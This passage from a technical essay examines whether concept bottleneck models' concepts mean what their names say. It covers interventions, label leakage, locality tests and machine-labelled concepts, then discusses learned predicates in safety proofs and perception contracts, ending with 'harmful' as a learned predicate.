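Some tests give the model help that no expert could give without knowing the answer. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) presents a system that captions an image and then classifies the caption. To simulate an intervention, its developers added to each caption the concept ranked highest for the image's true class. Accuracy on the 20 most often confused classes rose by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points. Any word the classifier associates with the class would have helped, whatever the word means.

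*NeRD* (2026) presents a model that writes out its reasoning about skin lesions. The developers corrected concepts only in the 73 test cases where both the diagnosis and at least one concept were wrong. An average of 2.26 corrections per case raised accuracy from 80.76 to 85.82 per cent. Accuracy could not have fallen, because every selected case was already misdiagnosed, though this selection may resemble a clinic that reviews flagged cases.

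Fewer studies have real people correct the concepts. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two. In the first, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with a bottleneck model as a second opinion. The model predicted 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right on 70 per cent of the study's images. Participants could move a slider for each concept, which immediately updated the model's diagnosis.

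In the second, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with a model that recognised the cards and suggested moves. One version of the model was 98.9 per cent accurate. The other was 81.3 per cent accurate, because Furby and colleagues had trained it on cards with a different design for aces and sevens. Only 52 of the players had sliders.

| | Skin images | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|
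| People who could correct | 12 | 52 |
| People who did | 7 | 23 |
| Corrections made | 93 | 243 |
| Classed as fixing an error | 48 | 83 |
| Classed as adjusting or exploring | 45 | 160 |
| Changed the model's answer | 14 | 29 |

Furby and colleagues counted a change as fixing an error if the person moved that slider only once for the image, to within 0.1 of either end. By that measure, about half of the experts' changes and two-thirds of the players' had another purpose, such as finding out how the model reacts. Concept models brought people's decisions closer to the model's but did not significantly raise their accuracy on the task, and showing the concepts without sliders had a similar effect. Interventions often increased trust, sometimes without good reason.

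The first study had seven active experts with ten images each, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. The same paper describes an earlier recommender system whose recommendations improved by 20 to 47 per cent when users edited concept values. Even so, the simulated curves assume that a person knows which values are wrong, corrects them without error and does nothing else, and these participants behaved quite differently.

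Human correctors could also test meaning in a way that copied labels cannot, because the simulated expert who copies them follows the training data's labelling conventions. In the knee data, for instance, a zero for "bone spur" may mean that nobody graded the knee. A radiologist correcting that value would use the term as her profession does. If the label predictor has learned the dataset's convention instead, her corrections should help less than the copied ones.

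### A stricter test

An improvement in label predictions after correcting concept values by hand shows that the label predictor gives the named values weight in roughly the expected direction. It doesn't show that the encoder's own values mean what they are named. In models that represent concepts as vectors or include unnamed units, it doesn't even show that the improvement came through the concept.

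Deliberately wrong corrections would add information about the label predictor. If a tester sets joint space narrowing to "none" in a knee that clearly has it, the grade should fall by about as much as it does for a predictor trained on true concepts. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) includes a related comparison. Raising the values of concepts that the labels marked as present increased accuracy on the birds from 76.5 to 83.2 per cent, while a control edit not matched to the labels reduced it to 53.5. On ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, the matched edit raised accuracy from 81.7 to 87.1 per cent and the control left it at 81.1. The choice of concepts to raise therefore mattered on both datasets. The matched edit also made about one in ten of the previously correct bird answers wrong.

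For embedding models, a wrong correction is weaker evidence. It selects the unaligned vector, and with alignment leakage the answer would get worse because that vector contains less information about the species. A better check would be to insert the "white wings" vector from a photograph of another white-winged species. If the answer moves towards that species, the vector carried more than wing colour. Skirzyński and colleagues used a simpler check of the same kind, with sham corrections that replaced concept values with the model's own rounded predictions.

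Correcting a concept by hand is the clearest test when the concept is irrelevant to the answer, because the correction should change nothing. In the example of four clusters of points, correcting the irrelevant concept "upper half" would lower accuracy from 86 to 50 per cent. Standard benchmarks consist mostly of concepts chosen for their relevance, so a change after correction can always be interpreted as proper use of the concept.

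The test should also use data that differ from the training set. Espinosa Zarlenga cites work by his own group reporting that leakage can severely weaken the response to corrections on such data. If a model leaks the make of the x-ray machine through an unnamed unit, corrections to its named signs may work well at the original hospital. At another hospital, the unnamed unit would push the grade the wrong way even after all ten signs were corrected.

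None of these checks shows what makes the encoder output "bone spur". To find that out, the tester has to change the input instead of the concept value. Skirzyński and colleagues count this as a second kind of intervention. For example, if the detector misses the dots on a cartoon robot, a user can enhance them in the image so that the detector picks them up.

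## What a concept predictor responds to in its input

An encoder can predict "black wings" correctly without responding to wings if something else in the photograph predicts the label equally well. How easily this happens depends largely on what the labels record.

### Labels that follow the species

Each photograph in the bird dataset was labeled by one crowdworker who was not a bird expert. Workers used similar terms differently, so some called a belly red and others rufous, a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues smoothed out these differences with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", every crow received it. They then dropped attributes that fewer than 10 species had after the vote, which cut the list from 312 to 112. They acknowledged exceptions, such as photographs that hide part of the bird and species whose appearance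 varies with sex or age.

After the vote, the "black wings" label depends only on the species, so it applies even to a crow whose wings are outside the frame. An encoder can get all 112 labels right by recognising the species from any reliable cue, such as the head, and outputting that species' list. Independent training doesn't prevent this, because although it normally keeps the species label from the encoder, the 112 concept labels in this dataset together identify the species and so give the encoder the same information.

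The attribute labels had a different meaning in the correction experiments on the same birds. When a part was not visible in a test photograph, Koh and colleagues set its attributes to "absent", regardless of the species' list. A crow with hidden wings was therefore labelled as having black wings in training but not during correction.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compares the voted labels with the original labels. They agreed on about 82 per cent of photograph-attribute pairs, and on about 84 per cent of the pairs that the crowdworkers had marked as most certain. The researchers conclude that an encoder can score well above 82 per cent on the voted labels only by using cues to the species. That is a little too strong, because some of the disagreements are crowdworkers' mistakes, which a careful observer would not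 repeat, though even a careful observer cannot see a wing that is outside the frame.

Without the vote, the attributes are no longer guaranteed to be enough to identify the species. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on each photograph's own attributes, the best one identified the species correctly only 37.5 per cent of the time. They do not treat this as an upper limit on accuracy, because the labels are noisy and a photograph can show more than yes-or-no labels record.

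### Saliency maps

Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to an output, to find the parts of a photograph that influenced each concept. They chose photographs on which the models had predicted the concepts correctly. The maps highlighted the whole bird for "wing pattern", and none of the three saliency methods highlighted the leg for "leg colour". Both results held for an independently trained model as well as a jointly trained one, so the incentive that joint training creates can't be the only cause.

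Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps but cautioned that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottleneck models. If a map highlights the whole bird, the encoder may be recognising the species, or the method may be locating the evidence poorly.

*On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) turned such maps into a score. For each photograph that contains a concept, the procedure checks whether the annotated body part lies inside the region that the concept's map marks as important. The score is the share of photographs that pass, averaged over concepts. According to Saralajew and colleagues, most concepts of standard bottleneck models failed, whichever of eight image networks the encoder was built on. This evidence is much broader than a few selected maps, but it still relies on the maps.

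### Covering part of the image

A more direct test alters the image and measures how much the concept value changes. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, call an encoder local if its value for a concept depends only on the part of the image that determines that concept. They blacked out either the concept's own region or the region of an unrelated concept. A local encoder should respond strongly to the first change and hardly at all to the second. They tested images of triangles and squares in fixed positions, everyday scenes from the COCO dataset with concepts such as "bowl", and the birds. The table gives the average change in the concept value, which runs from 0 to 1.

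| Images | Model | Own region covered | Unrelated region covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Standard | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes | Concept embedding | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Everyday scenes | Standard | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Everyday scenes | Concept embedding | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Birds | Standard | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Birds | Label-free | 0.053 | 0.052 |

For the standard model, the gap between the two columns is large for the shapes (which vary independently), smaller for the scenes, and almost zero for the birds (whose labels follow the species). In one example, covering a bird's tail did not change its predicted tail colour.

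Raman and colleagues suggest that concept embedding models and a similar probabilistic design could reduce the problem, mainly because these models did better on a different test. The table gives little support for this, because the embedding model responded to an unrelated region of the shapes almost as much as to the right one, and on the other images it hardly responded to either. Saralajew and colleagues interpret the bird results as insensitivity to the concept's region.

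The other test allowed any change to the pixels outside a concept's region and searched for the change that moved the concept value most. On the shapes, this search could move the concept values of standard seven-layer encoders all the way from one answer to the other, even though the encoders were perfectly accurate and the training data contained no correlations to exploit. The concept values of embedding models moved by 0.72 on average. Such changes can produce images unlike any photograph, so this test shows an encoder's worst case, while the masking results are closer to its ordinary behaviour.

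Raman and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why accuracy doesn't imply locality. Suppose an encoder already knows some concepts perfectly, and s facts about them serve as clues to another concept. Each clue is right with probability at least 1 − α and applies to at least a share β of the images. Then some predictor that uses only the clues has an error of at most

α + (1 − β)^s.

If the clues occur independently, the second term is the chance that no clue applies. With 15 clues, each 95 per cent reliable and applying to a fifth of the images, the bound is 0.05 + 0.035, or 8.5 per cent. An encoder could therefore predict "black wings" with over 91 per cent accuracy using no information from the wings.

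Raman and colleagues argue that when an encoder predicts a concept from other parts of the image, the prediction no longer reflects the presence of the concept and becomes less robust to changes in those parts. This kind of inference is often right, as when a birdwatcher sees only a crow's head and concludes that its wings are black, but it can fail when a bird differs from others of its species. An encoder that infers wing colour from the head will report black wings on a crow with white ones, which is when a person would most want to know the actual colour.

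### The head as a stand-in

To measure how much the birds' concept values depend on distant parts of the image, Saralajew and colleagues replaced the usual image network with versions in which each feature depends only on a small square patch. They trained these encoders on concept labels alone, then fitted a linear classifier to identify the species from the concept values.

| Patch behind each feature | Attributes correct | Species identified from concept values |
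|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Rounding the values to yes or no hardly changed the first row (72.6 per cent), so the information about species does not depend on the decimals. The encoder outputs the attributes typical of the species, as its labels require. Part of the fall occurs because small patches miss shapes and patterns that legitimately identify an attribute, as well as misleading evidence. Saralajew and colleagues add that changing the network may alter more than the patch size.

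With small patches, a concept value can be traced to an exact place in the photograph without a saliency method. With 33-pixel patches and voted labels, the strongest response fell near the correct body part 80 per cent of the time for concepts about the head, but only 18 per cent for concepts about the body. For many body, wing and tail concepts it fell on the head instead, because the head is the best cue to the species. Restricting the encoder to small patches therefore did not ensure that it used the body part the concept describes.

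They then blurred the body part named by each concept. In the patch-based model, the concept value fell by an average of 0.76 for concepts about the head and 0.14 for concepts about other parts, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a concept embedding model, whose probabilities run from 0 to 1, the average fall was only 0.034, about twice the fall from blurring a random area. Yet the blur changed the embedding model's predicted species in 19 per cent of cases, with almost no sign of this in the concept values.

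### When better labels help

If class-level labels are the cause, labelling each image separately should help. Saralajew and colleagues retrained the patch-based model on each photograph's own labels. The share of concepts whose strongest response fell near the right part rose from 18 to 46 per cent for body concepts, but dropped from 80 to 59 per cent for head concepts. It was still only 8 per cent for tail concepts and 4 per cent for leg concepts.

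The clearest success comes from *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024), which trained bottleneck models on a controlled dataset of 10,000 synthetic images of three playing cards. The concepts were the individual cards, and the models predicted the hand's poker rank. In two versions of the dataset, every image had its own accurate labels and the cards appeared in many combinations. In a third, each rank always consisted of the same three cards, just as each bird species always has the same attributes.

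Concept accuracy was above 99.9 per cent in all three versions. Furby and colleagues used a saliency method to measure how much of the positive evidence for each card lay on that card rather than the other two. With varied combinations, the share was mostly between 70 and 80 per cent. For a network trained without concept labels, it was 30 to 40 per cent. With fixed hands, the share was low for most cards.

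The reason is easiest to see in the straight flush. The two and the four of hearts appeared only in that hand, so the encoder could not learn from the labels which card was which. The four of clubs appeared in two hands that had no other card in common, and the encoder learned to use the right card. But appearing in different hands was not always enough. According to the published list of hands, the four of diamonds was just as distinguishable as the four of clubs, yet it did not get a high share.

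On real chest x-rays the benefit was less consistent. The concepts were findings such as an enlarged heart, labelled by software that extracts them from radiologists' reports. Furby and colleagues compared the saliency maps with outlines drawn by two radiologists. Models trained on each x-ray's own labels produced different maps for different findings, but on average no finding had more than about 40 per cent of its positive evidence inside the outline. Models trained on x-rays that all shared the same few findings highlighted the same areas for every finding. These models scored better on "lung opacity", probably because the area they highlighted for every finding overlapped with the correct one.

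Raman and colleagues found a similar effect on the shapes, the scenes and the birds. When an encoder was trained on more combinations of concepts, its value for a concept varied less between images with the same true label.

### Birds on new backgrounds

The test in which Koh and colleagues moved birds onto new backgrounds provides counterevidence. On the new backgrounds, the bottleneck models made far fewer species errors than the standard model, although their attribute errors doubled. The vote that ties attributes to species helps explain the gain. In training, each species always appeared against one type of place, but every attribute belonged to at least 10 species and so appeared against at least 10 types. Background therefore predicted attributes much less well than species, so relying on it would have helped the encoder less.

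This result, from what Koh and colleagues called a toy experiment, shows that training on concepts can make an encoder rely less on a misleading cue when the cue is less correlated with the concepts than with the answer. It doesn't show that the encoder used the right part of the bird. They cut out each bird whole, so an encoder that inferred wing colour from the head could do so equally well on the new background.

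### Concepts labelled by other models

Labels for each image are expensive, so many recent systems get them from vision-language models, which are trained on images and text together. Nicola Debole and colleagues, in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, describe the usual procedure:

1. A language model lists concepts that should help to tell the classes apart.
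2. A vision-language model labels the training images. CLIP gives each image a similarity score for each concept's description, while Grounding DINO, which finds described objects in images, gives a yes or no and a bounding box.
3. The developers train an encoder on these labels, or use CLIP's scores directly as the concept values.
4. They fit a linear label predictor, usually with a penalty that keeps the number of concepts behind each answer small.

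This procedure doesn't guarantee that a concept is visible. Furby and colleagues cite a published example where such a model assigned the concept "long tail with white stripes" to a bird whose tail was hidden. Moreau and colleagues' news classifier adds an image's similarity score to that of the accompanying text, so a high label doesn't show whether the image or the text contained the concept.

Debole and colleagues compared machine labels with human ones on birds, celebrity faces and synthetic objects, using the human concept lists for all systems. On the birds, 97 per cent of the concepts that Grounding DINO marked were also in the human labels, and it found 90 per cent of those labels. The corresponding figures for CLIP were 53 and 58 per cent. On the faces, the figures for the best labeller, LLaVA, were 69 and 67 per cent, and on the synthetic objects the best results were only about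 30 per cent.

They then trained bottleneck models on these labels. The answer was the bird's species or the celebrity's gender.

| Model | Source of labels | Faces: answer F1 | Faces: concept score | Birds: answer F1 | Birds: concept score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | People | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Naïve | LLaVA | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| LaBo | CLIP | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
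| Label-free | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The paper describes the concept score as an AUC, for which guessing gives 0.5. Many of the scores are far below 0.5, so the scale is probably different and only comparisons between models are safe. On the faces, every machine-labelled model was at least as good as the standard one at predicting the answer and much worse at predicting the concepts. On the birds, the label-free model nearly matched the standard one on the answer, but its concept score was 0.25, against 0.91 for the standard model.

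The basketball team's name hidden in the concept "young" is an illustration in this paper, not a measured case, but the measurements make something like it plausible. By the F1-gap measure, which has a maximum of 1, leakage on the faces was 0.41 for the standard model, 0.92 for VLG-CBM and 0.99 for the model labelled by LLaVA. Every model's concept values also predicted gender better than all 39 true attributes combined, so some of the information must have come from outside those attributes. In the standard model, the concepts that leaked most were "big lips" and "bald".

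### Names that carry no meaning

The proof in *Concept Flow Models* that a long enough list of random concepts keeps the classes separable has a simple counterpart in models that use CLIP's scores directly. Suppose CLIP represents an image by a vector z of d numbers and each concept description by a vector t of the same length. The value of concept j is the product tⱼ·z, and a linear label predictor gives a class the score

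Σⱼ wⱼ(tⱼ·z) = (Σⱼ wⱼtⱼ)·z.

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear classifier on the image vector, with no concepts in it. If the list contains d descriptions whose vectors are linearly independent, suitable weights wⱼ can reproduce any such classifier, whatever the descriptions mean. A penalty on the weights or a short list limits this freedom, but some published systems use up to ten thousand concepts, while a typical image vector has only a few hundred numbers. According to a 2026 revision of *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* by Huang, Lai and Yue, *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found in practice that accuracy stayed high even with irrelevant concepts when a linear pipeline could bypass the bottleneck.

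Debole and colleagues had suspected this because the machine-labelled models were less accurate on the bird images with the 112 human-chosen attributes than their developers had reported with longer lists. LaBo, which uses CLIP's scores directly, lost the most accuracy. The shorter list is one possible explanation, but LaBo was also the only model in the comparison without an image network pretrained on birds.

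Concept names can also lose their meaning through the labelling. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced every concept name with meaningless text and rebuilt the models. VLG-CBM still correctly classified some of the images shown in the paper from only one or two of the nonsense concepts. Its standard procedure assigns each concept to particular classes and looks for it only in images of those classes. If a nonsense phrase belongs to the class "heron", Grounding DINO can mark it as present only in pictures of herons, so the encoder learns to detect herons under a meaningless name.

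The majority vote on the birds has a milder form of the same defect, because the class also determines which images get the label. The same procedure may have inflated Grounding DINO's 97 per cent precision on the birds, if Debole and colleagues kept it when they collected the labels. For comparison, the 2026 paper includes a version of VLG-CBM that searches every image for every concept, so its labels don't depend on the image's class.

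## Learned predicates in safety rules and formal proofs

An encoder that detects herons under a meaningless name can still sort birds correctly. The name matters much more when an engineer uses the encoder's output as a premise in a rule or proof, because every later step assumes the premise is true.

Suppose an engineer proves that a car brakes if a pedestrian is present. Let x be the camera image, g(x) the pedestrian detector's output and f(x) the car's action. A proof can refer only to the quantities in its model, so it establishes the following:

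for every image x, if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "brake".

Pedestrians need a different guarantee, that the car brakes whenever someone is in front of it. To prove this, the engineer needs a second premise, that g(x) = "yes" whenever someone is in front of the car. This premise is about people on the street, so analyzing f and g alone cannot establish it. Marconato and colleagues raise this problem as a consequence of reasoning shortcuts. If the "pedestrian" value stands for something else, a tool that uses it to verify that a vehicle always stops for pedestrians is no longer useful. All 27 encoders that fit the stop-or-go labels obey the rule about the symbols.

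When the detector raises a false alarm, the car brakes unnecessarily but hits nobody, whereas a missed pedestrian breaks the guarantee. If the detector never outputs "yes", the proved statement is true of every car, even one that never brakes, because its condition never applies. Such a detector can still have high concept accuracy, since most frames contain no pedestrian. For the rule "drive on only if the crossing is clear", the dangerous error is a false "clear". The relevant error rate therefore depends on the rule, but concept accuracy combines both rates.

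### Putting a neural network inside a specification

A specification states precisely what a system must do, and a verifier tries to prove that the system does it. Most specifications for neural networks concern simple relations between inputs and outputs, such as "a tiny change to the image must not change the answer". Nobody can write a formula over pixels that picks out every possible stop sign. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) proposed training a second network, g, to detect stop signs. The specification then requires the network being verified, f, to decelerate whenever g, which they call a specification network, detects a stop sign.

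To check such a property, their program turns both networks into one logical formula. Each neuron gets a variable, and an equation links it to the variables in the layer before. The usual kind of neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. The program then adds the opposite of the property (g detects a stop sign and f does not decelerate) and uses a constraint solver to search for pixel values that satisfy the whole formula. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the property holds for every possible image. Any values it finds are a counterexample.

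Xie and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, with 2,200 verification tasks. The networks were small, with at most three hidden layers of 35 neurons, and the traffic sign images were 16 pixels wide. One property required the network under test to predict a given class whenever the specification network did. For the digits, the solver timed out once and found counterexamples in every other case. For the traffic signs, it proved the property for every network.

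Xie and colleagues suspect that the success on traffic signs is due to the images' low resolution. A specification network that never reported its class would produce the same result, for the same reason as the detector that never outputs "yes". A proof of this kind therefore needs to come with evidence that g outputs "yes" on images of the class it is named for.

The solver checks whether two networks agree, so it can't detect an error that both make. Xie and colleagues advise developers to train the specification network on different data, and preferably with a different architecture. That may not be enough if both start from the same pretrained network, as the swapped bird models did. Xie and colleagues also suggest that regulators could supply reference networks. This would help a manufacturer that can't train a good one, but if every manufacturer verified its cars against the same reference,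 all the proofs would have the same blind spots.

"Every possible image" also includes random noise, which no car will meet. When the researchers verified a property over all inputs, the counterexamples mostly looked like noise. They added an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, and restricted the property to images that it reproduced well. The counterexamples then resembled digits and were useful for debugging. But "resembles the training data" is also a learned predicate, and the proof doesn't cover an unusual street scene that the autoencoder reproduces badly.

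### The arithmetic of missed frames

Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 1 frame in 1,000, and the car brakes if any of ten consecutive frames gives a "yes". The rule fails only if the detector misses all ten. The proof of the braking rule is the same whether the errors are independent or dependent, but the chance of failure is different. If the errors are independent, it is (10⁻³)¹⁰ = 10⁻³⁰. If they are fully dependent, so that missing one frame means missing all ten, it is 10⁻³.

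Between these extremes, some pedestrians may be invisible to the detector in every frame while the remaining misses are independent:

| Cause of the misses | Chance of missing all ten frames |
|---|---|
| All independent | 10⁻³⁰ |
| 1 miss in 1,000 comes from a pedestrian the detector never sees | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 miss in 10 comes from such a pedestrian | 10⁻⁴ |
| All come from such pedestrians | 10⁻³ |

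Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so persistent misses are likely, and even a very small share of them determines the result. An encoder that responds to upright, walking figures rather than to people in general could miss someone in a wheelchair in all ten frames.

A test on unrelated photographs gives the same miss rate, 1 in 1,000, for every row of the table, so a tester has to count whole encounters to tell the rows apart. If n encounters pass without a ten-frame miss, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a rate of one in a million therefore takes about 3 million encounters without such a miss, and no feasible test could support a rate of 10⁻³⁰.

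The same assumption appears in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes much broader guarantees. The paper notes that if two redundant components fail independently, each at most 1/n of the time, both fail together at most 1/n² of the time. Its examples are cameras, radar and laser scanners that detect the same objects, and groups of different models that screen inputs for malice. If two detectors each miss 1 in 1,000 pedestrians, and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. If the second detector misses a tenth of the pedestrians that the first one misses, the joint rate is one in 10,000. Independence is easier to believe for a camera and a radar than for two image networks trained on the same labels.

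Dependence between errors sometimes helps. Dalrymple and colleagues also consider a guarantee that needs the model of the world to be right at every step. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, they say the guarantee holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.001, that is 99 per cent for ten steps and 37 per cent for a thousand. If the errors all occurred together, the bound would stay at 99.9 per cent for any number of steps. For a given error rate, persistent errors hurt a rule that needs one correct frame in ten but help a guarantee that needs every frame to be correct, so a proof that uses an error rate must also state how the errors cluster.

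### Contracts between perception and control

Engineers who verify vehicles have developed a way to state what a proof needs from its perception module. A perception contract gives, for each true state of the world, the set of outputs that the module may produce. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it by two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every state and environment that the contract covers, the module's actual output lies in the permitted set.
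- **Correctness:** the system stays safe whichever permitted output the module gives.

The contract states the missing premise about the street. For a pedestrian detector, it might require a "yes" when someone stands within 40 metres in daylight and allow either answer in fog. The controller therefore has to be safe in fog whichever answer it gets, for example by driving slowly. The predicate no longer has to match the name "pedestrian present" exactly in all conditions, but someone must know the conditions in which it does.

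*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) describes such contracts as assuming a bound on a vision module's accuracy that is tight enough for a proof. Whether the bound is tight enough can be settled mathematically, but whether the module meets it has to be measured, because the module is a black box.

Li and colleagues applied the method to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2.3 kilometres from the runway. Their algorithm samples positions and lighting conditions, records the perception module's outputs and fits a permitted range around them. It then computes every path the aircraft could take if the outputs stayed within that range. If some paths leave the safe corridor, the algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller sets, drops the lighting conditions with the largest errors and tries again.

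After 12 rounds, it found a set of lighting conditions for which the landing was provably safe if the contract holds. The contract covered 92.4 per cent of the sampled outputs, but the proof needs it to cover 100 per cent of outputs. With a sample of 40,000, a standard statistical bound puts true coverage at 91.5 per cent or more with 99.9 per cent confidence, although the bound strictly applies to a range chosen before the sampling.

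The missing coverage did not cause a failure in the tests. All 30 simulated landings in the approved conditions were safe, and 98.6 per cent of their readings met the contract. That result is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent. Eight of 10 landings left the safe corridor in lighting that the algorithm had rejected. Some of that lighting was close to normal, but glare from the sun prevented the module from finding the runway markings. For a drone that flew through a series of gates, the contract covered only 72.4 per cent of the sampled outputs. All 20 of the drone's test flights in approved conditions were safe, but 19 of 20 in other conditions were unsafe.

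Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested how replacing perfect detectors with real ones affects a safe controller. They simulated a car that keeps its lane and follows another vehicle, in 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. The car was safe in all 54 when the controller received the true distances and angles. When two widely used image networks supplied these inputs instead, the car crashed or left its lane in 45 combinations, which were all those with fog and rain. The researchers chose the fog and rain to be extreme, so 45 out of 54 does not estimate the risk in ordinary driving. But the controllers were the same in both tests, so the failures came from errors in the measured distances and angles.

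They then used the contract in reverse. For each reading, a second network proposes a set of states that the car might be in, and the controller acts on the most dangerous of them. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe combinations safe, and trips took only 2.8 per cent longer on average. In the logs of the other 12, the true state was sometimes outside the proposed set, so the condition of their safety theorem did not hold. Nine of these 12 used the same steering controller, which suggests that the harm from a perception error depends a good deal on the controller.

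The proposed sets contained the true state in 91.2 per cent of the readings from new scenarios. Coverage can be much lower than this average in a particular condition, just as a detector with a low average miss rate can miss the same pedestrian in every frame. Li and colleagues also warn that their guarantees hold only while the conditions in use follow the same distribution as the samples.

### A proof about yes and no, and a controller that reads scores

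Even with a perfect detector, a proof can cover different inputs from the ones the controller receives. Take the rule that a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and a controller that adds up the two concept values and stops if the sum is at least 0.75. An engineer who checks all four combinations of yes (1) and no (0) finds that the controller obeys the rule each time:

| Pedestrian | Red light | Sum | Action |
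|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | go |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | stop |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | stop |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | stop |

In use, the controller receives scores. An image with a pedestrian but no traffic light might score 0.6 for the pedestrian and 0.1 for the light. Both scores round to the correct answer, but their sum is only 0.7, so the car drives on. The proof covers only the four points where each score is 0 or 1, while the scores can lie anywhere in the square between them.

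Training can widen this gap. Suppose the detector gives 0.9 to people on the road and 0.6 to people on the pavement, so the "pedestrian" score also indicates where they are. A controller that learns from human drivers will learn to stop at 0.9 and drive on at 0.6, because drivers stop for people on the road and drive past people on the pavement. The controller may drive well, but it does not follow the rule "if a pedestrian is present, stop". Nobody has checked whether the detector always gives 0.9 to a child who is about to step off the kerb.

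One remedy is to give the controller the rounded value, so that the proof and the controller use the same input, though hard concepts usually lower accuracy. Another is to prove the rule for every score that rounds to "yes". For the controller above, this proof would fail, and the verifier would return a counterexample such as the pair 0.6 and 0.1. The method of Xie and colleagues allows this kind of check because it runs both networks on the same image. If the controller also receives the image or an unnamed channel, the check has to include that input too.

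### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proofs from vehicles to advanced AI in general. They define a guaranteed safe system as having three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of a violation.

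"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks possible specifications from level 0 (none) to level 7 (a complete encoding of everything people might want) by how much safety each would give if it succeeded. Level 3 consists of hand-written rules for limited properties. Level 4 combines logic with neural networks that supply "learned bindings of certain human concepts to real physical states". A proof that uses a learned "pedestrian" predicate belongs at level 4. The ranking assumes success, which at level 4 requires the network to have bound the right concept.

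Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't give strong guarantees, because tests rely on the inputs in use resembling the test inputs. The same limit applies to a proof that uses a learned predicate, however rigorous its logic, because testing is how anyone finds out whether the predicate means what its name says.

They have a partial answer, which draws on earlier work by Sanjit Seshia, a co-author, and others. A specification can often describe the whole system instead of its parts. Engineers can state formally that a car must not collide with anything, even though they can't formally define a correct object detector. The proof then depends less on what the names mean. A car that keeps its distance from every solid object doesn't need to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post. It still needs to sense the object, so the proof requires a contract that models sensing errors, and engineers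 must still show that the car's sensing conforms to it.

Critics might also object that the world is too complicated for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply in three ways:

- A model can include its own uncertainty, and the verifier can take this into account.
- The most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that carry out complex plans reliably, which would be impossible if nobody could predict the world well.
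- Every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

The last reply is strong within its limits, since a written contract for "pedestrian" is easier to challenge than an unwritten assumption. The second is weaker because it makes an accurate model plausible, but not one whose variables have names that a person can check. The paper itself expresses doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. To handle human behaviour, it suggests listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe under all of them, which is also how a contract treats a sensor that may be wrong. However, a wide set can make it impossible to prove that any useful action is safe.

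### "Harmful" as a learned predicate

Unlike "pedestrian", "harm" does not name a physical object. Dalrymple and colleagues call it a vague predicate because people disagree about borderline cases, and they note that whether a piece of advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world. They consider instead requiring that a chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but this would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network.

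One formal definition of harm, proposed as a starting point, gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and each situation a default utility, the normal level to expect. An action causes harm if the outcome is below the default and a different action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a chatbot recommends a painkiller, and the patient has an allergic reaction, an outcome with a utility of 0.4. If the default is 0.7 and another painkiller would have led to 0.8, the advice caused harm. If the default were 0.3, or if no alternative would have led to a better outcome, the advice would not have caused harm.

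The definition is precise, but the difficulty now lies in choosing the utilities and defaults. "Harmful" is also harder to learn than "bone spur", which a radiologist can see in the image. The chatbot's text doesn't contain the default or the alternative painkiller, so a classifier that reads only this text has to rely on signs that usually go with harm.

In language models, at least two such signs are likely to go with harm in the training examples. Harmful requests often use alarming words, and a model trained for safety usually refuses them. A probe on the model's activations could therefore learn harm, alarming wording, the model's tendency to refuse, or some mixture. The following invented examples separate them:

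| Text | Harmful | Alarming words | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threat (in training) | yes | yes | yes |
| Request for a recipe (in training) | no | no | no |
| How to kill a frozen computer program | no | yes | no |
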